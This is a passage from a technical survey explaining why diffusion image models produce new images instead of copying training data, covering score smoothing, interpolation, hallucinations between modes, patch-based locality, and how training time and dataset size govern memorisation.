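where each z is random noise and b sets the amount of blur. Late in sampling, D(y) is almost exactly the nearest training example. If y is much closer to x₁ than to any other example, all M copies give x₁. If y is about equally close to x₂, some copies give x₂ and the mean lies between the two, so the smoothed score pulls y towards a point between them.

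Scarvelis and colleagues proved that as the sampling steps get smaller, every sample approaches the mean of M training examples, possibly with repeats. With training points at −1 and 1 and M = 4, the possible samples are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Groups of examples that lie close together get more weight than scattered groups. Every such mean is in the convex hull of the training set, so the samples are interpolations in the hull sense.

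The quality of the new samples depends on the amount of blur. With 500 training points from a checkerboard pattern, the unblurred sampler returned copies of them, and moderate blur brought the samples closer to the true distribution. Heavy blur spread the samples over the whole convex hull, including the empty squares, which made the fit much worse. On curved surfaces in three dimensions, the mean of a few close neighbours lies near the surface, so moderate blur filled the gaps between sparse training points.

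The method also worked on photographs of butterflies at 128 × 128 pixels. It scored 0.011 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, while a diffusion network trained for more than five hours scored 0.022. The averaged butterflies had softer details but looked plausible because the insects line up from picture to picture. Scarvelis and colleagues do not expect this to work for most photographs, whose averages rarely look like photographs. For faces, they averaged the compressed codes that an autoencoder assigns to the pictures and decoded the result, which gave varied, plausible faces of lower quality than the best diffusion networks produce. Averaging pixels therefore can't explain how networks make new photographs, but averaging in a suitable representation might partly explain it.

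### Two training points

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, investigates whether ordinary training smooths the score, and works out where the samples then end up. The simplest case has one dimension and two training examples, −1 and 1. At noise level σ, the best denoiser returns tanh(x/σ²), so the exact score is

(tanh(x/σ²) − x) / σ².

At low noise, tanh(x/σ²) is almost −1 for negative x and almost 1 for positive x. The score therefore jumps at zero, and the sampler moves every point to the nearer training example.

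Chen trained two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay to fit this score. They learned a gentler slope across the middle, and a function with three straight pieces describes the result well:

| Position of x | Smoothed score |
|---|---|
| x ≤ −(1 − δ) | (−1 − x) / σ² |
| between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ | δx / ((1 − δ)σ²) |
| x ≥ 1 − δ | (1 − x) / σ² |

Here δ is how far inwards from each example the network keeps the low-noise form of the exact score. Stronger weight decay makes δ smaller and the gentle middle region wider. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the exact score at x = 0.2 is 80 and the smoothed score is about 2.2.

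Weight decay has this effect because, for a two-layer ReLU network with one input, penalising large parameters is essentially the same as penalising the total change in the function's slope. At σ = 0.1, the slope changes by a total of 20,000 for the exact score but only 222 for the smoothed score. The smoothing adds little to the training loss because noisy training inputs hardly ever fall in the middle. The point x = 0.2, for example, is eight standard deviations from the nearer training example.

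Chen proves a version of this for low noise with δ = kσ, where k is a constant. The three-piece function keeps the training error below a small limit, and its total change in slope is less than twice the minimum for any function that does so. The proof concerns this idealised trade-off between error and smoothness and does not show that gradient descent finds the function.

We can now follow a sample. A deterministic sampler moves x by −σ · score for each unit increase in σ, so in the middle region

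dx/dσ = −kx / (1 − kσ).

Under this rule, x/(1 − kσ) stays constant, so a point that starts at x in the middle region at noise level σ ends at x/(1 − δ) when the noise reaches zero. Points outside the middle region end at −1 or 1. With k = 1 and σ = 0.5, δ is 0.5, so a point at 0.2 ends at 0.4 instead of 1, while a point at 0.7 still ends at 1.

Most samples in this example are still copies. If we add noise with σ = 0.5 to the two training examples and denoise the results with the smoothed score, about 16% of the noisy points start between −0.5 and 0.5, and these spread out over the whole interval from −1 to 1. The other 84% land exactly on a training example. The limit on training error in Chen's proof also requires k to be at least about 1.9, and fewer than 3% of the samples then end strictly between the examples. The example explains how new samples can arise, but not why exact copies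 are so rare in large image models.

### Slower along the manifold but not towards it

In more dimensions, smoothing changes the score in some directions but not in others. If the two examples are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the plane, the horizontal part of the score behaves as before. The vertical part is −y/σ², where y is the height above the axis. This is already a straight line, so a penalty on changes of slope doesn't alter it.

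During sampling, a point's height above the line that contains the data shrinks in proportion to σ. With k = 1, a point at (0.2, 0.3) when σ = 0.5 moves to (0.36, 0.06) when σ = 0.1 and ends at (0.4, 0). It reaches the line without landing on a training example. Chen proves this for any number of dimensions when the training examples are evenly spaced along a straight line.

Stopping the exact sampler early, by contrast, only gives noisy training examples. Some other ways of regularising the score, such as capping its size where data are rare, also tend to make samples approach the line more slowly and leave them scattered around it.

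*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik et al., 2025) extends the idea to curved surfaces. The score is the gradient of the log density, so smoothing the score by the same amount everywhere amounts to smoothing the log density. Kernel density estimation, an older method, smooths the density itself, which spreads probability away from the surface.

A Gaussian shows the difference between smoothing the density and smoothing the log density. Suppose the noisy data have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the direction across the surface, and we smooth with a Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 0.1. Smoothing the density widens the data's spread to about 0.1. The log density is a parabola, so smoothing it averages shifted copies of that parabola, which only raises or lowers it. After rescaling so that the total probability is one, the standard deviation is still 0.01.

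Farghly and colleagues prove that if the training data lie in a flat subspace, smoothing the log density in all directions gives exactly the same result as smoothing it only along the subspace, because displacement perpendicular to the subspace cancels out of the weights on the training examples. On a curved surface the two results are only approximately equal, and how close they are depends on how sharply the surface bends.

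Their analysis describes the distribution whose score is the smoothed score at one fixed, low noise level. A sampler reaches that distribution if it takes enough extra correction steps, but *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) points out that ordinary reverse diffusion generally produces a different one. Chen's analysis follows the sampler to the end of the process, but only for data on a straight line.

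Chen's experiments cover cases that the proofs do not. Small networks trained without weight decay on points from a curved two-dimensional surface, in spaces of up to 20 dimensions, still produced samples along the surface between the training points. Gradient-based training may therefore smooth the score without an explicit penalty. *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), a less technical account, suggests that an image model could combine traces of two cat pictures into a third, but none of these experiments used photographs.

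### Which surface the samples follow

When Chen spaced the training points evenly around a circle, the samples formed a polygon. They lay almost on the straight lines between neighbouring points, which run inside the circle. With eight points on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of each side is 0.076 from the circle, and with 16 points it is 0.019. Such samples interpolate within the convex hull of the training points. This approximates interpolation along the manifold well when the data are dense compared with the manifold's curvature, but photographs are much sparser in pixel space than the points in this example.

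Other kinds of smoothing can produce samples along curves. Farghly and colleagues kept the training points fixed and changed the directions in which they smoothed the score. The samples then followed different surfaces, such as a circle when they smoothed along that circle. The training points alone do not determine the surface, so the network's inductive bias must determine it.

*Diffusion Model's Generalization Can Be Characterized by Inductive Biases* (He, Qiu and Tao, 2026) proposes a way to predict the surface from the training set. At each noise level, the method computes the ridges of the log density of the noised training examples. As with height on a mountain ridge, the log density falls steeply to either side but changes less along the crest. For two training points, the ridge is the line through both.

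They divide sampling into three stages. A sample first comes near the ridge, then moves closer to it from the side, and finally slides along it towards a training example. The network's errors across the ridge determine how closely samples approach it, while its errors along the ridge determine how far the samples remain from the training examples. A model can therefore produce new samples on the ridge if it is accurate across the ridge and inaccurate along it.

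He and colleagues calculated these errors for networks with a fixed random first layer. With two training points, a limited number of units causes errors only along the line between them, so samples reach the line but remain spread out on it. Adding units reduces the spread and brings the model closer to copying the training points. In their experiments, samples clustered near the two points when the training loss gave more weight to low noise levels, and spread along the line when it gave them less.

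With training points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), the ridge bends, and the generated samples followed the bend. Smoothing therefore does not always produce straight-line averages, even in two dimensions. He and colleagues also trained a model on handwritten 4s and 8s, each compressed to 32 numbers. Over 200 sampling runs, the average distance to the estimated ridge fell for most of the process and then levelled off at a small value. Samples moved more slowly along the ridge, so they had little time to reach the training examples.

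The ridge makes manifold interpolation easier to test because researchers can compute it from the training data before generating a sample. However, real data may not lie on the ridge. The evidence comes from small problems, and the explicit link to training holds only for the random-feature networks.

A model may find the right surface long before it learns how the data are distributed along it. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a 2026 result by Shen and colleagues on models that have learned the score only coarsely. Such models can approach a distribution that is concentrated near the right surface and has a density comparable to the true one. With n examples, the error falls at close to the usual statistical rate of 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. Without assumptions about the smoothness of the density, the error in recovering the true distribution on a k-dimensional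 surface falls only like n^(−1/k), so halving it takes about a million times as many examples if k = 20. Plausible samples between the training points are therefore weak evidence that a model generates each kind of image with the right frequency.

### Whether noise in the training target fills the gaps

Researchers disagree about why the learned score differs from the exact one. Chen attributes the difference to a bias toward smooth functions. Vastola (2025), in *Generalization Through Variance*, argues that randomness in the training target is a major cause. The target depends on a single clean example and equals the exact score only on average.

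The target is most random between examples. With the earlier training points, −1 and 1, and σ = 0.5, an input at x = 0 could have come from either example, so the target is 4 or −4 with equal probability and its variance is 16. An input at x = 1 almost certainly came from the example at 1, so the variance is only 0.02. A network trained on a limited number of noisy inputs tends to make its largest errors where the target varies most.

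Vastola calculated that, averaged over many possible training runs, these errors make the sampler behave as if it followed the exact score with some extra random movement, mainly in the regions between examples. If the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, this movement tends to stay along the surface. Like Chen's mechanism, Vastola's can therefore fill gaps without scattering samples in all directions.

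The size of the effect depends on the ratio of model features to noisy training inputs. If the number of inputs grows while the number of features stays fixed, the extra movement disappears. In an example with training points at −1, 0 and 1, a higher ratio changed the learned distribution more, especially when sampling stopped at a higher noise level. Vastola notes that the largest change was not obviously the best.

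The features also influence which gaps between training points the samples fill. With four training points at the corners of a square, some models put samples along the sides and others along the diagonals, depending on the type of feature and the square's orientation. Target noise can fill gaps, but in the simplest version of the theory, the extra movement it adds can also push samples out of them.

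For image models, however, Bertrand and colleagues found that training on a much less random target did not reduce sample quality. They also report that both targets give nearly the same training loss in high dimensions, and conclude that target noise is not a primary cause of generalisation.

Mirafzali and Marinescu suggest that the number of dimensions explains much of the disagreement. In low-dimensional examples like Vastola's, several training points remain plausible sources of a noisy input for longer, so target noise can matter more. But Chen's small networks learned from the exact score, with no randomness in the target, and still produced samples between the training points. Target noise is therefore not needed to produce such samples, even in one or two dimensions, although it may add to the effect.

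Vastola's account also has trouble explaining why separately trained models agree. If the extra movement comes from errors that differ between training runs, two models should fill the same gap with different samples. Vastola replies that sampling averages over these errors, but if they averaged out completely, they could not move samples away from the training examples. For photographs, the evidence favours Bertrand and colleagues' explanation, which is that the network fails to fit the exact solution.

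### Samples where no data exist

The training set {−1, 1} could come from a distribution that covers the interval between the two points or from one that consists of the two points alone. A sample at 0.4 is a success in the first case and an error in the second. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) study such errors in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They call a sample a hallucination if the true distribution gives it almost no probability, and they use the term "mode interpolation" for hallucinations that lie between separate clusters, or modes, of real data.

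In their simplest experiment, Aithal and colleagues drew data from three narrow Gaussian clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from each, so real data almost never occur there. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 examples still put some samples in the gaps. These were so uncommon that the researchers generated 100 million samples to map them clearly. Samples in the gaps became rarer with more training data or more sampling steps. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 also reduced the number between it and its neighbour.

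A second experiment used 25 clusters in a square grid. The model produced samples between nearest neighbours but not across the diagonals, which are about 1.4 times as long. Rotating the grid by 45 degrees rotated the pattern too, so the pattern depended on the distances between clusters, not on the horizontal and vertical axes.

The learned score was smooth where the true score changes abruptly between clusters. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the true score and kept the sampling procedure, no samples fell in the gaps, which is strong evidence that the smoothed score causes the errors. The same smoothness lets a model avoid copying, but here it produced samples in gaps that 50,000 examples should have been enough to reveal.

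Deliberate smoothing carries the same risk. Zhou and colleagues reduce copying by dividing the exponents in the denoiser's weights by a temperature. With training points at −1 and 1, σ = 0.1 and x = 0.02, the nearer point normally gets 98% of the weight. A temperature of 4 reduces this to 73%. Zhou and colleagues warn that too high a temperature gives distant training points influence and moves samples away from the image manifold.

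A model can also combine recognisable parts wrongly. Aithal and colleagues made black-and-white images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half and never more than once per image. About 5% of the images generated by a model trained on this collection contained two copies of the same shape.

Aithal and colleagues conclude that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation. The network is not averaging the pixels of training images, which would produce faint, overlapping shapes. On a two-dimensional map of activity in the network's narrowest layer, images with two squares appeared between images with a square near the top and images with a square near the bottom. The map is suggestive, but compressing many dimensions into two can distort the distances between points.

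The best-known possible example of mode interpolation is a hand with the wrong number of fingers. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still produced hands with missing fingers or with six to eight of them. Some people blame such errors on training photographs in which hands are small or partly hidden, but this result shows that those photographs are not the only cause. The experiment is weaker evidence for mode interpolation, because it does not show that the malformed hands lie between clusters of normal ones. A network that gives too little weight to distant parts of an image could make the same mistake.

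### Detecting the errors

During sampling, the denoiser repeatedly estimates the final clean image. Aithal and colleagues found that this estimate settles in the later steps for most valid samples but keeps changing for many hallucinations. They therefore measured the estimate's variance over a chosen range of steps and removed samples whose variance exceeded a threshold.

| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
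|---|---|---|
| Three clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The result for hands comes from only about 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves. Even at the higher figures, the filter would raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Among 1,000 images of shapes, about 50 would be wrong, and the filter would remove about 48 of these and about 48 valid images.

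Chen's two-point example suggests why the method works. In the middle region, the estimated clean value is x/(1 − δ), so it changes whenever the sampler's fresh noise changes x. Close to a training example, the estimate stays at −1 or 1. A deterministic sampler adds no fresh noise, and in this idealised example its estimate would never change, so the method would detect nothing.

By the same reasoning, high variance may indicate that a sample lies between training examples, whether or not it is wrong. If the true data covered the whole interval from −1 to 1, a valid new sample at 0.4 would have the same unstable estimate as a hallucination. The experiments with clusters could not test this, because every sample in a gap was an error.

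Hallucinations can accumulate if people train new models on the output of old ones. Aithal and colleagues repeated this process with the grid of clusters, using only generated data after the first round. Each model reproduced the previous model's errors and added more, and by the twentieth generation the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. Removing high-variance samples before each round reduced this accumulation much more than removing the same number at random.

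## Locality: recombining patches of training images

Smoothing the score lets a model generate images between whole training examples, but a blend of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure. Kamb and Ganguli propose that a model can also create new images by combining parts of different training images. The result need not lie between any of them.

Kamb and Ganguli started from the design of convolutional networks. Such a network is local, meaning that it computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood of the input. It is also equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. They worked out the best denoiser among those that are local, and the best among those that are both local and equivariant.

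### One training image per pixel

Let P_q(y) be the patch of the noisy image y around pixel q, and let xᵢ(q) be the value of that pixel in training image i. The best local denoiser estimates the clean value of pixel q as

D_q(y) = Σ wᵢ,q(y) xᵢ(q), with wᵢ,q(y) = exp(−|P_q(y) − P_q(xᵢ)|²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|P_q(y) − P_q(xⱼ)|²/2σ²).

This is the earlier formula for the best denoiser, except that the weights compare patches instead of whole images, so each pixel has its own set of weights. As the noise falls, one weight in each set grows to 1 through the same feedback as before, but it can belong to a different training image for each pixel. Adjacent pixels have largely overlapping patches, so their largest weights tend to belong to compatible training images. Pixels whose patches don't overlap don't influence each other within a sampling step, so one corner of a sample can follow one training image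 and the opposite corner another.

The equivariant version also compares each patch with training patches from every other position, so the top left of a training image can supply a pixel at the bottom right of a sample. Equivariance without locality only allows shifted copies of whole training images. Most convolutional networks surround the image with a border of zeros, and a patch that includes part of the border contains information about its position. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the formula to account for this, so it uses only training patches at the same distance from an edge when calculating a pixel near that edge.

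They prove that if sampling converges, it produces a patch mosaic, an image in which every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around that pixel. Their simplest example has one black and one white training image, and uses 3 × 3 patches. Every pixel of a sample must be black or white and match the majority of the nine pixels in the patch centred on it. Any pattern of horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfies this rule. A 32 × 32 image whose edges wrap around has about 4.9 million such patterns, and stripes are only one kind of mosaic. The unrestricted best denoiser would generate only the two training images.

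### Predicting a network's pictures one by one

Kamb and Ganguli trained ResNets and U-Nets on four datasets of small images, then gave each network and the formula the same starting noise. For each dataset they compared 100 pairs of images using r², which is 1 when one image's pixel values perfectly predict the other's. The table gives the median r² for the equivariant patch formula and for the whole-image formula, which can only reproduce training images.

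| Data and network | Patch formula | Whole-image formula |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The whole-image formula achieves an r² well above zero, presumably because images made from the same noise share a coarse layout. An r² of 0.77 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but values around 0.95 are far above this baseline.

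The formula needs no training, but the side length of its patches at each noise level comes from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli compared each network's output at every step with the formula's output for different patch sizes, and kept the size that agreed best. The patches shrank as the noise fell, down to 3 × 3 in the last few steps. A short list of patch sizes can't contain the details of individual pictures, so this calibration doesn't account for the agreement. The exact figures depend on the sampler. They come from networks that took 150 sampling steps and a formula that took 20. When both took 20 steps, the medians for the ResNets were between 0.90 and 0.94, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the difference.

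On faces, the U-Net matched the formula without equivariance better than the one with it (0.90 against 0.85). Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA portrait, so knowing a pixel's position helps. The U-Net's neighbourhoods can cover the whole image, so it can determine each pixel's position. The ResNet's neighbourhoods cover at most 17 × 17 pixels of the 32 × 32 image, and its faces were less well structured.

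The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often produced the same extra leg or sleeve from the same noise. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide. Whether a region becomes a trouser leg then depends only on its immediate surroundings, so nothing limits the total to two. This is better evidence than Aithal and colleagues had that mode interpolation explains malformed hands, because the formula predicts individual errors. However, it comes from small pictures of clothes, and nobody has shown that extra fingers in large generators have the same cause.

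Attention layers let every part of an image draw on every other part, which the formula rules out. For the U-Net with attention, Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch sizes from the ResNet. Some of the U-Net's pictures were incoherent and closely matched the formula's, while others were coherent and barely resembled them. In the largest group, the network produced a recognisable object with much the same colours and layout as the formula's jumbled mosaic. Patch matching therefore accounts for much of the picture, but it doesn't explain why the object is recognisable.

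*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* divides sampling into an early phase, when the image is still essentially noise, and a late phase, when it has the structure of the data. Local denoisers can work in both phases but necessarily fail in a narrow window between them, which experiments on MNIST located. A model might therefore need long-range information only during this window.

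### Local denoising in other architectures

If locality came only from convolution, transformers should not show it. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared four CIFAR-10 models, including two built on transformers, with the best denoiser for the training set. All four were close to it at low and high noise, but far from it at noise levels between about 0.3 and 10. At those intermediate levels, the models made similar errors on the same noisy image, so the errors can't be accidents of training.

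Niedoba and colleagues then measured how much each output pixel changed when they slightly altered each input pixel. For one of the U-Nets, half of this sensitivity fell within a 3 × 3 patch at a noise level of 0.03 and within a 13 × 13 patch at a noise level of 30. The other models gave consistent results.

Niedoba and colleagues explain why training towards a whole-image target produces a local network. The inputs used in training are always noisy versions of training images. When the noise is light, even a small patch is enough to identify the original image, so a patch denoiser and a whole-image denoiser produce the same output. When the noise is very heavy, neither can identify the image, and both return roughly the average of the training set. The training loss therefore barely penalises a local network at most noise levels. Their outputs differ on the partly denoised images that arise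 during sampling. On those images, at noise levels below about 3, patch denoisers predicted the network's output better than the best whole-image denoiser did.

They built a complete generator from this idea by denoising overlapping patches separately and averaging the results where they overlapped. In the more flexible version, the network's measured sensitivity determined the shapes of the patches. When this version and the networks started from the same noise, their CIFAR-10 samples had an average similarity of 0.55, measured by the copy-detection network SSCD. The best whole-image denoiser reached 0.34, and the smoothed score of Scarvelis and colleagues reached 0.23. Recombining patches therefore describes these networks better than blending whole images does. However, the patch generator's samples looked clearly worse than the networks' because small errors midway through sampling built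 up into visible flaws.

### Locality from the data

Both groups had to measure a trained network to find its patch sizes. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the patches from the training images. It uses the Wiener filter, the same best linear denoiser that Wang and colleagues used. For each output pixel, this filter weights every input pixel, and the weights are large where the two pixels vary together strongly enough to stand out from the noise.

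An example with two pixels shows how this produces locality. Suppose both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. At σ = 1, the filter estimates the first pixel by giving a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. The neighbour adds less information as the noise falls because the pixel's own value becomes more accurate. In most photographs, the correlation between two pixels weakens with the distance between them. The filter therefore relies on a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise falls, as the trained networks do, although convolution is not built into its formula.

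The account also predicts that locality should fail where distant pixels vary together. In CelebA-HQ, a collection of centred portraits, the two eyes vary together, and networks trained on it were sensitive to such distant pixels. Lukoianov and colleagues tested the prediction more directly by editing a training set, too slightly for anyone to see, so that chosen pixels varied together. A network trained on the edited images developed the corresponding non-local pattern of sensitivity. Since only the data had changed, this is strong evidence that the data shape the pattern.

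Architecture may still matter. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment with shuffled faces suggests that convolution makes correlations between nearby pixels easier to learn. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects image quality, but say its main role is to capture the locality already in the data. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* goes further and argues from experiments on 1,000 portraits that neither locality nor dataset statistics alone can explain new images.

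### How far a linear denoiser goes

Lukoianov and colleagues also tested the Wiener filter alone as an image generator. Its images matched those of U-Nets better than did images from all the recent formulas derived from the best whole-image denoiser, including Kamb and Ganguli's patch formula. They then replaced the square patches in that formula with patches derived from the filter. The modified formula gave the best match on CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ and a collection of animal faces, and it no longer needed a trained network for calibration.

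A linear filter can do so well because, at low noise, it treats new images much as a trained network does. Noisy versions of a new photograph fall in regions that contain almost no training inputs, so the training loss hardly constrains the network there. When Lukoianov and colleagues added a little noise to CIFAR-10 test images, the best whole-image denoiser replaced each one with the closest training image, while a trained network kept the coarse structure and removed the noise. The Wiener filter has a similar effect because it preserves the patterns that vary more strongly than the noise and shrinks the rest.

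With a linear denoiser, the amount of each feature in the final image depends on how well the starting noise aligns with that feature, according to the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*. For Gaussian data with standard deviation λ along some pattern, a deterministic sampler that starts at noise level σ multiplies the amount of that pattern in the noise by λ/√(λ² + σ²). The sampler therefore keeps more of the strong patterns, such as broad areas of light and dark, than of the weak ones.

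Niedoba and colleagues got a less favourable result for the linear denoiser. Its CIFAR-10 samples had a similarity of 0.34 to the networks' samples, no better than the whole-image denoiser's and well below the 0.55 for patches. The studies used different patch shapes and tests, so their rankings are not directly comparable. When Niedoba and colleagues measured the error at each step, patches beat the linear denoiser mainly at noise levels between 0.3 and 3, which suggests that each approach works better at different noise levels.

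A linear denoiser can only be part of the explanation. It turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian samples, which have the right average and the right correlations between pairs of pixels but lack the sharp edges and distinct objects of real photographs. It predicts the broad layout of a trained model's images well, but something non-linear has to add the rest.

### How much a patch reveals

A larger patch contains more useful context but also makes it easier to identify the training image it came from. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) work out how these two effects balance. They consider any denoiser that makes the best possible estimate of each pixel from restricted information about the noisy image, such as a local patch.

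Identifying one image out of n takes log₂ n bits of information, just as finding one card among 32 takes five yes-or-no questions. Let I be the mutual information between the noisy patch and the clean image, meaning the average number of bits that the patch reveals about the image. Hunt and colleagues prove that, for large training sets and large patches, the remaining uncertainty about which training image produced the patch is

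log₂ n − I if I is below log₂ n, and 0 otherwise.

Each pixel's estimate is a weighted average over many training images, so no single image determines it, unless the uncertainty is zero. In that case, one training image has all the weight and the pixel copies its value.

Suppose the pixels are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each noisy pixel reveals ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, which is half a bit at σ = 1. A 5 × 5 patch reveals 12.5 bits, so preventing memorisation takes more than 2^12.5, or about 5,800, training images. Biroli and colleagues derived the same formula from volumes, but for the whole image instead of the 25 pixels of a patch.

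With 50,000 training images, log₂ n is 15.6 bits, which limits the patch as follows:

| Noise level σ | Bits revealed per pixel | Most pixels before memorising | Side of a square patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | 205 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 31 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

The patch has to shrink as the noise falls. Kamb and Ganguli had measured this in trained networks but could not predict it. Real pixels allow larger patches than independent pixels do, because neighbouring pixels carry partly the same information. Hunt and colleagues prove that the critical patch size for independent pixels is a lower limit for any data with the same variances.

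The critical size is also roughly the best size for denoising. In one test at σ = 1, 7 × 7 patches worked best. Patches of 5 × 5 left out useful context and gave poor results on both training and test images. Patches of 15 × 15 restored a training image perfectly but a test image badly. Hunt and colleagues also computed the remaining uncertainty directly for 5 × 5 patches, and it matched the theory on artificial data. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA they could calculate only an upper limit on the information, and the results were consistent with that limit.

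A patch must also be large enough to include the correlations that help with denoising at each noise level. If larger images required ever larger patches, the critical patch would be too small unless the amount of training data also grew greatly. Hunt and colleagues show that natural images largely avoid this problem because they have similar statistics at every scale. The logarithm of the number of training images only has to grow in proportion to the image's width to the power ε, where ε is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If ε is 0.2 and 50,000 images are enough at one width, about 250,000 are enough at twice that width. If the logarithm had to grow in proportion to the number of pixels, doubling the width would require about 6 × 10¹⁸ images.

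The size of the patches now has two explanations, one based on correlations between pixels and one based on avoiding memorisation. They predict very similar sizes on MNIST and on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so the shrinking patches don't show which one is right. More data would hardly help to distinguish them, because at high noise the critical side length grows like σ√(ln n), so going from 50,000 to 5 million images enlarges it by only about a fifth.

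Hunt and colleagues also compared the local formula with trained diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention. On four datasets, the formula predicted individual pictures with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, but only early in training. Agreement peaked after 10 to 30 epochs and then slowly declined. At that early stage, two networks trained on separate halves of the data produced nearly the same pictures from the same noise, and so did the formulas built from each half. Patch matching can therefore account for the convergence across datasets described earlier, at least at this stage, but it does not describe what these networks learn afterwards. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the effects of architecture and training, such as a possible bias towards linear functions.

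### Pixels with only a few values

The same reasoning applies to discrete data. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, study models in which each pixel takes one of K values and noise replaces some pixels with random values. The best local denoiser again averages over training patches, but each patch's weight now depends on how many of its pixels differ from those in the noisy patch. With two possible values and half the pixels replaced at random, each mismatch divides the weight by three.

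Trained convolutional networks closely matched this formula when patches were small. On CIFAR-10 reduced to eight values, with 5,000 training images, the network and the formula gave the same most likely value 92% of the time for 3 × 3 patches and 82% for 7 × 7 patches. Larger patches have many more possible contents, so the training set covers a smaller share of them, and the output for the rest depends on how the network generalises.

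This matters even more in masked diffusion, where the noise hides some pixels completely and leaves the others intact. The exact formula then averages only over training patches that match every visible pixel. If there are none, it gives no answer, but trained networks still do. Bechara and colleagues therefore included near matches and fitted how much each mismatch should matter, which described the networks better in eight of the nine settings they report. The fitted value describes what the networks do when no patch matches exactly, but does not yet explain why.

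### Copying, interpolating or neither

A patch mosaic doesn't reproduce a training example, so it isn't memorised by the definition used for generators. Yet the formula needs the entire training set, and at the end of sampling each pixel's value comes directly from a training patch. Whether this counts as copying depends on the size of the patch. Thousands of photographs contain nearly the same 3 × 3 piece of sky, so such a patch isn't specific to any one of them. A patch that contains a whole sofa might come from one photograph, and if the patch is as large as the image, the formula only copies training images. Niedoba and colleagues suggest that the patch weights could help identify which training images influenced a sample, which would be useful in copyright disputes.

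A mosaic is also not an interpolation between whole images. The convex hull of the black image and the white image contains only uniform greys, so every striped sample lies outside it. A mosaic can lie outside the hull because each pixel has its own weights, while a point in the hull must use the same weights for all its pixels. The process does interpolate at high noise, when each pixel's estimate is an average over many training images. As the noise falls, the average narrows to the closest patch, so the final step is closer to a nearest-neighbour rule.

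Manifold interpolation is no better as a general description. A mosaic can lie on the data manifold, but the formula doesn't require it to lie between neighbouring training images there, and an image of three-legged trousers is not on the manifold. Recombination is a more accurate name. It produces valid new images when distant parts can vary independently, as a shirt's pattern and the background usually can. Where the parts are constrained by each other, as with the number of legs, it produces errors that require information from outside the patch to correct.

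## How training time, data and model size decide between copying and novelty

Patch matching describes a network's pictures most accurately early in training. If training continues long enough, a large network starts to copy its training images, and Bonnaire and colleagues measured how long this takes.

### Two training times

They trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted the copies with the nearest-neighbour ratio test. They also measured the FID, a standard distance between two sets of images, which compares the features an image-recognition network computes from them. A lower FID is better.

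The FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 training steps (parameter updates), however many faces the training set contained. The first copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces. The network trained on 1,024 faces made no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47% of its pictures were copies after 1.62 million. By the same rule, a network trained on 32,768 faces would start copying after about 10 million steps. In the run on that larger set, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps, so any overfitting was slight.

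A fixed number of repetitions per image does not explain this rule. Repetition was a plausible cause because each step used 512 images, so at 300 steps per image the network had seen every image about 154,000 times when copying began, whatever the size of the training set. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 faces and used the whole training set in every step. Each network then saw every face once per step, yet copying still started later in proportion to the number of faces. A network trained on 512 faces had therefore seen each face about four times as often when copying began as one trained on 128. The result was the same for artificial data from two Gaussian clusters, with up to 4,096 examples.

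Doubling the number of channels in each layer, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, halved both the training time needed to produce good pictures and the time until the first copies appeared. Network size therefore hardly affects how many training faces a network needs to produce good pictures before it starts copying. From the figures above, the minimum is about 330 faces.

### Smooth parts first

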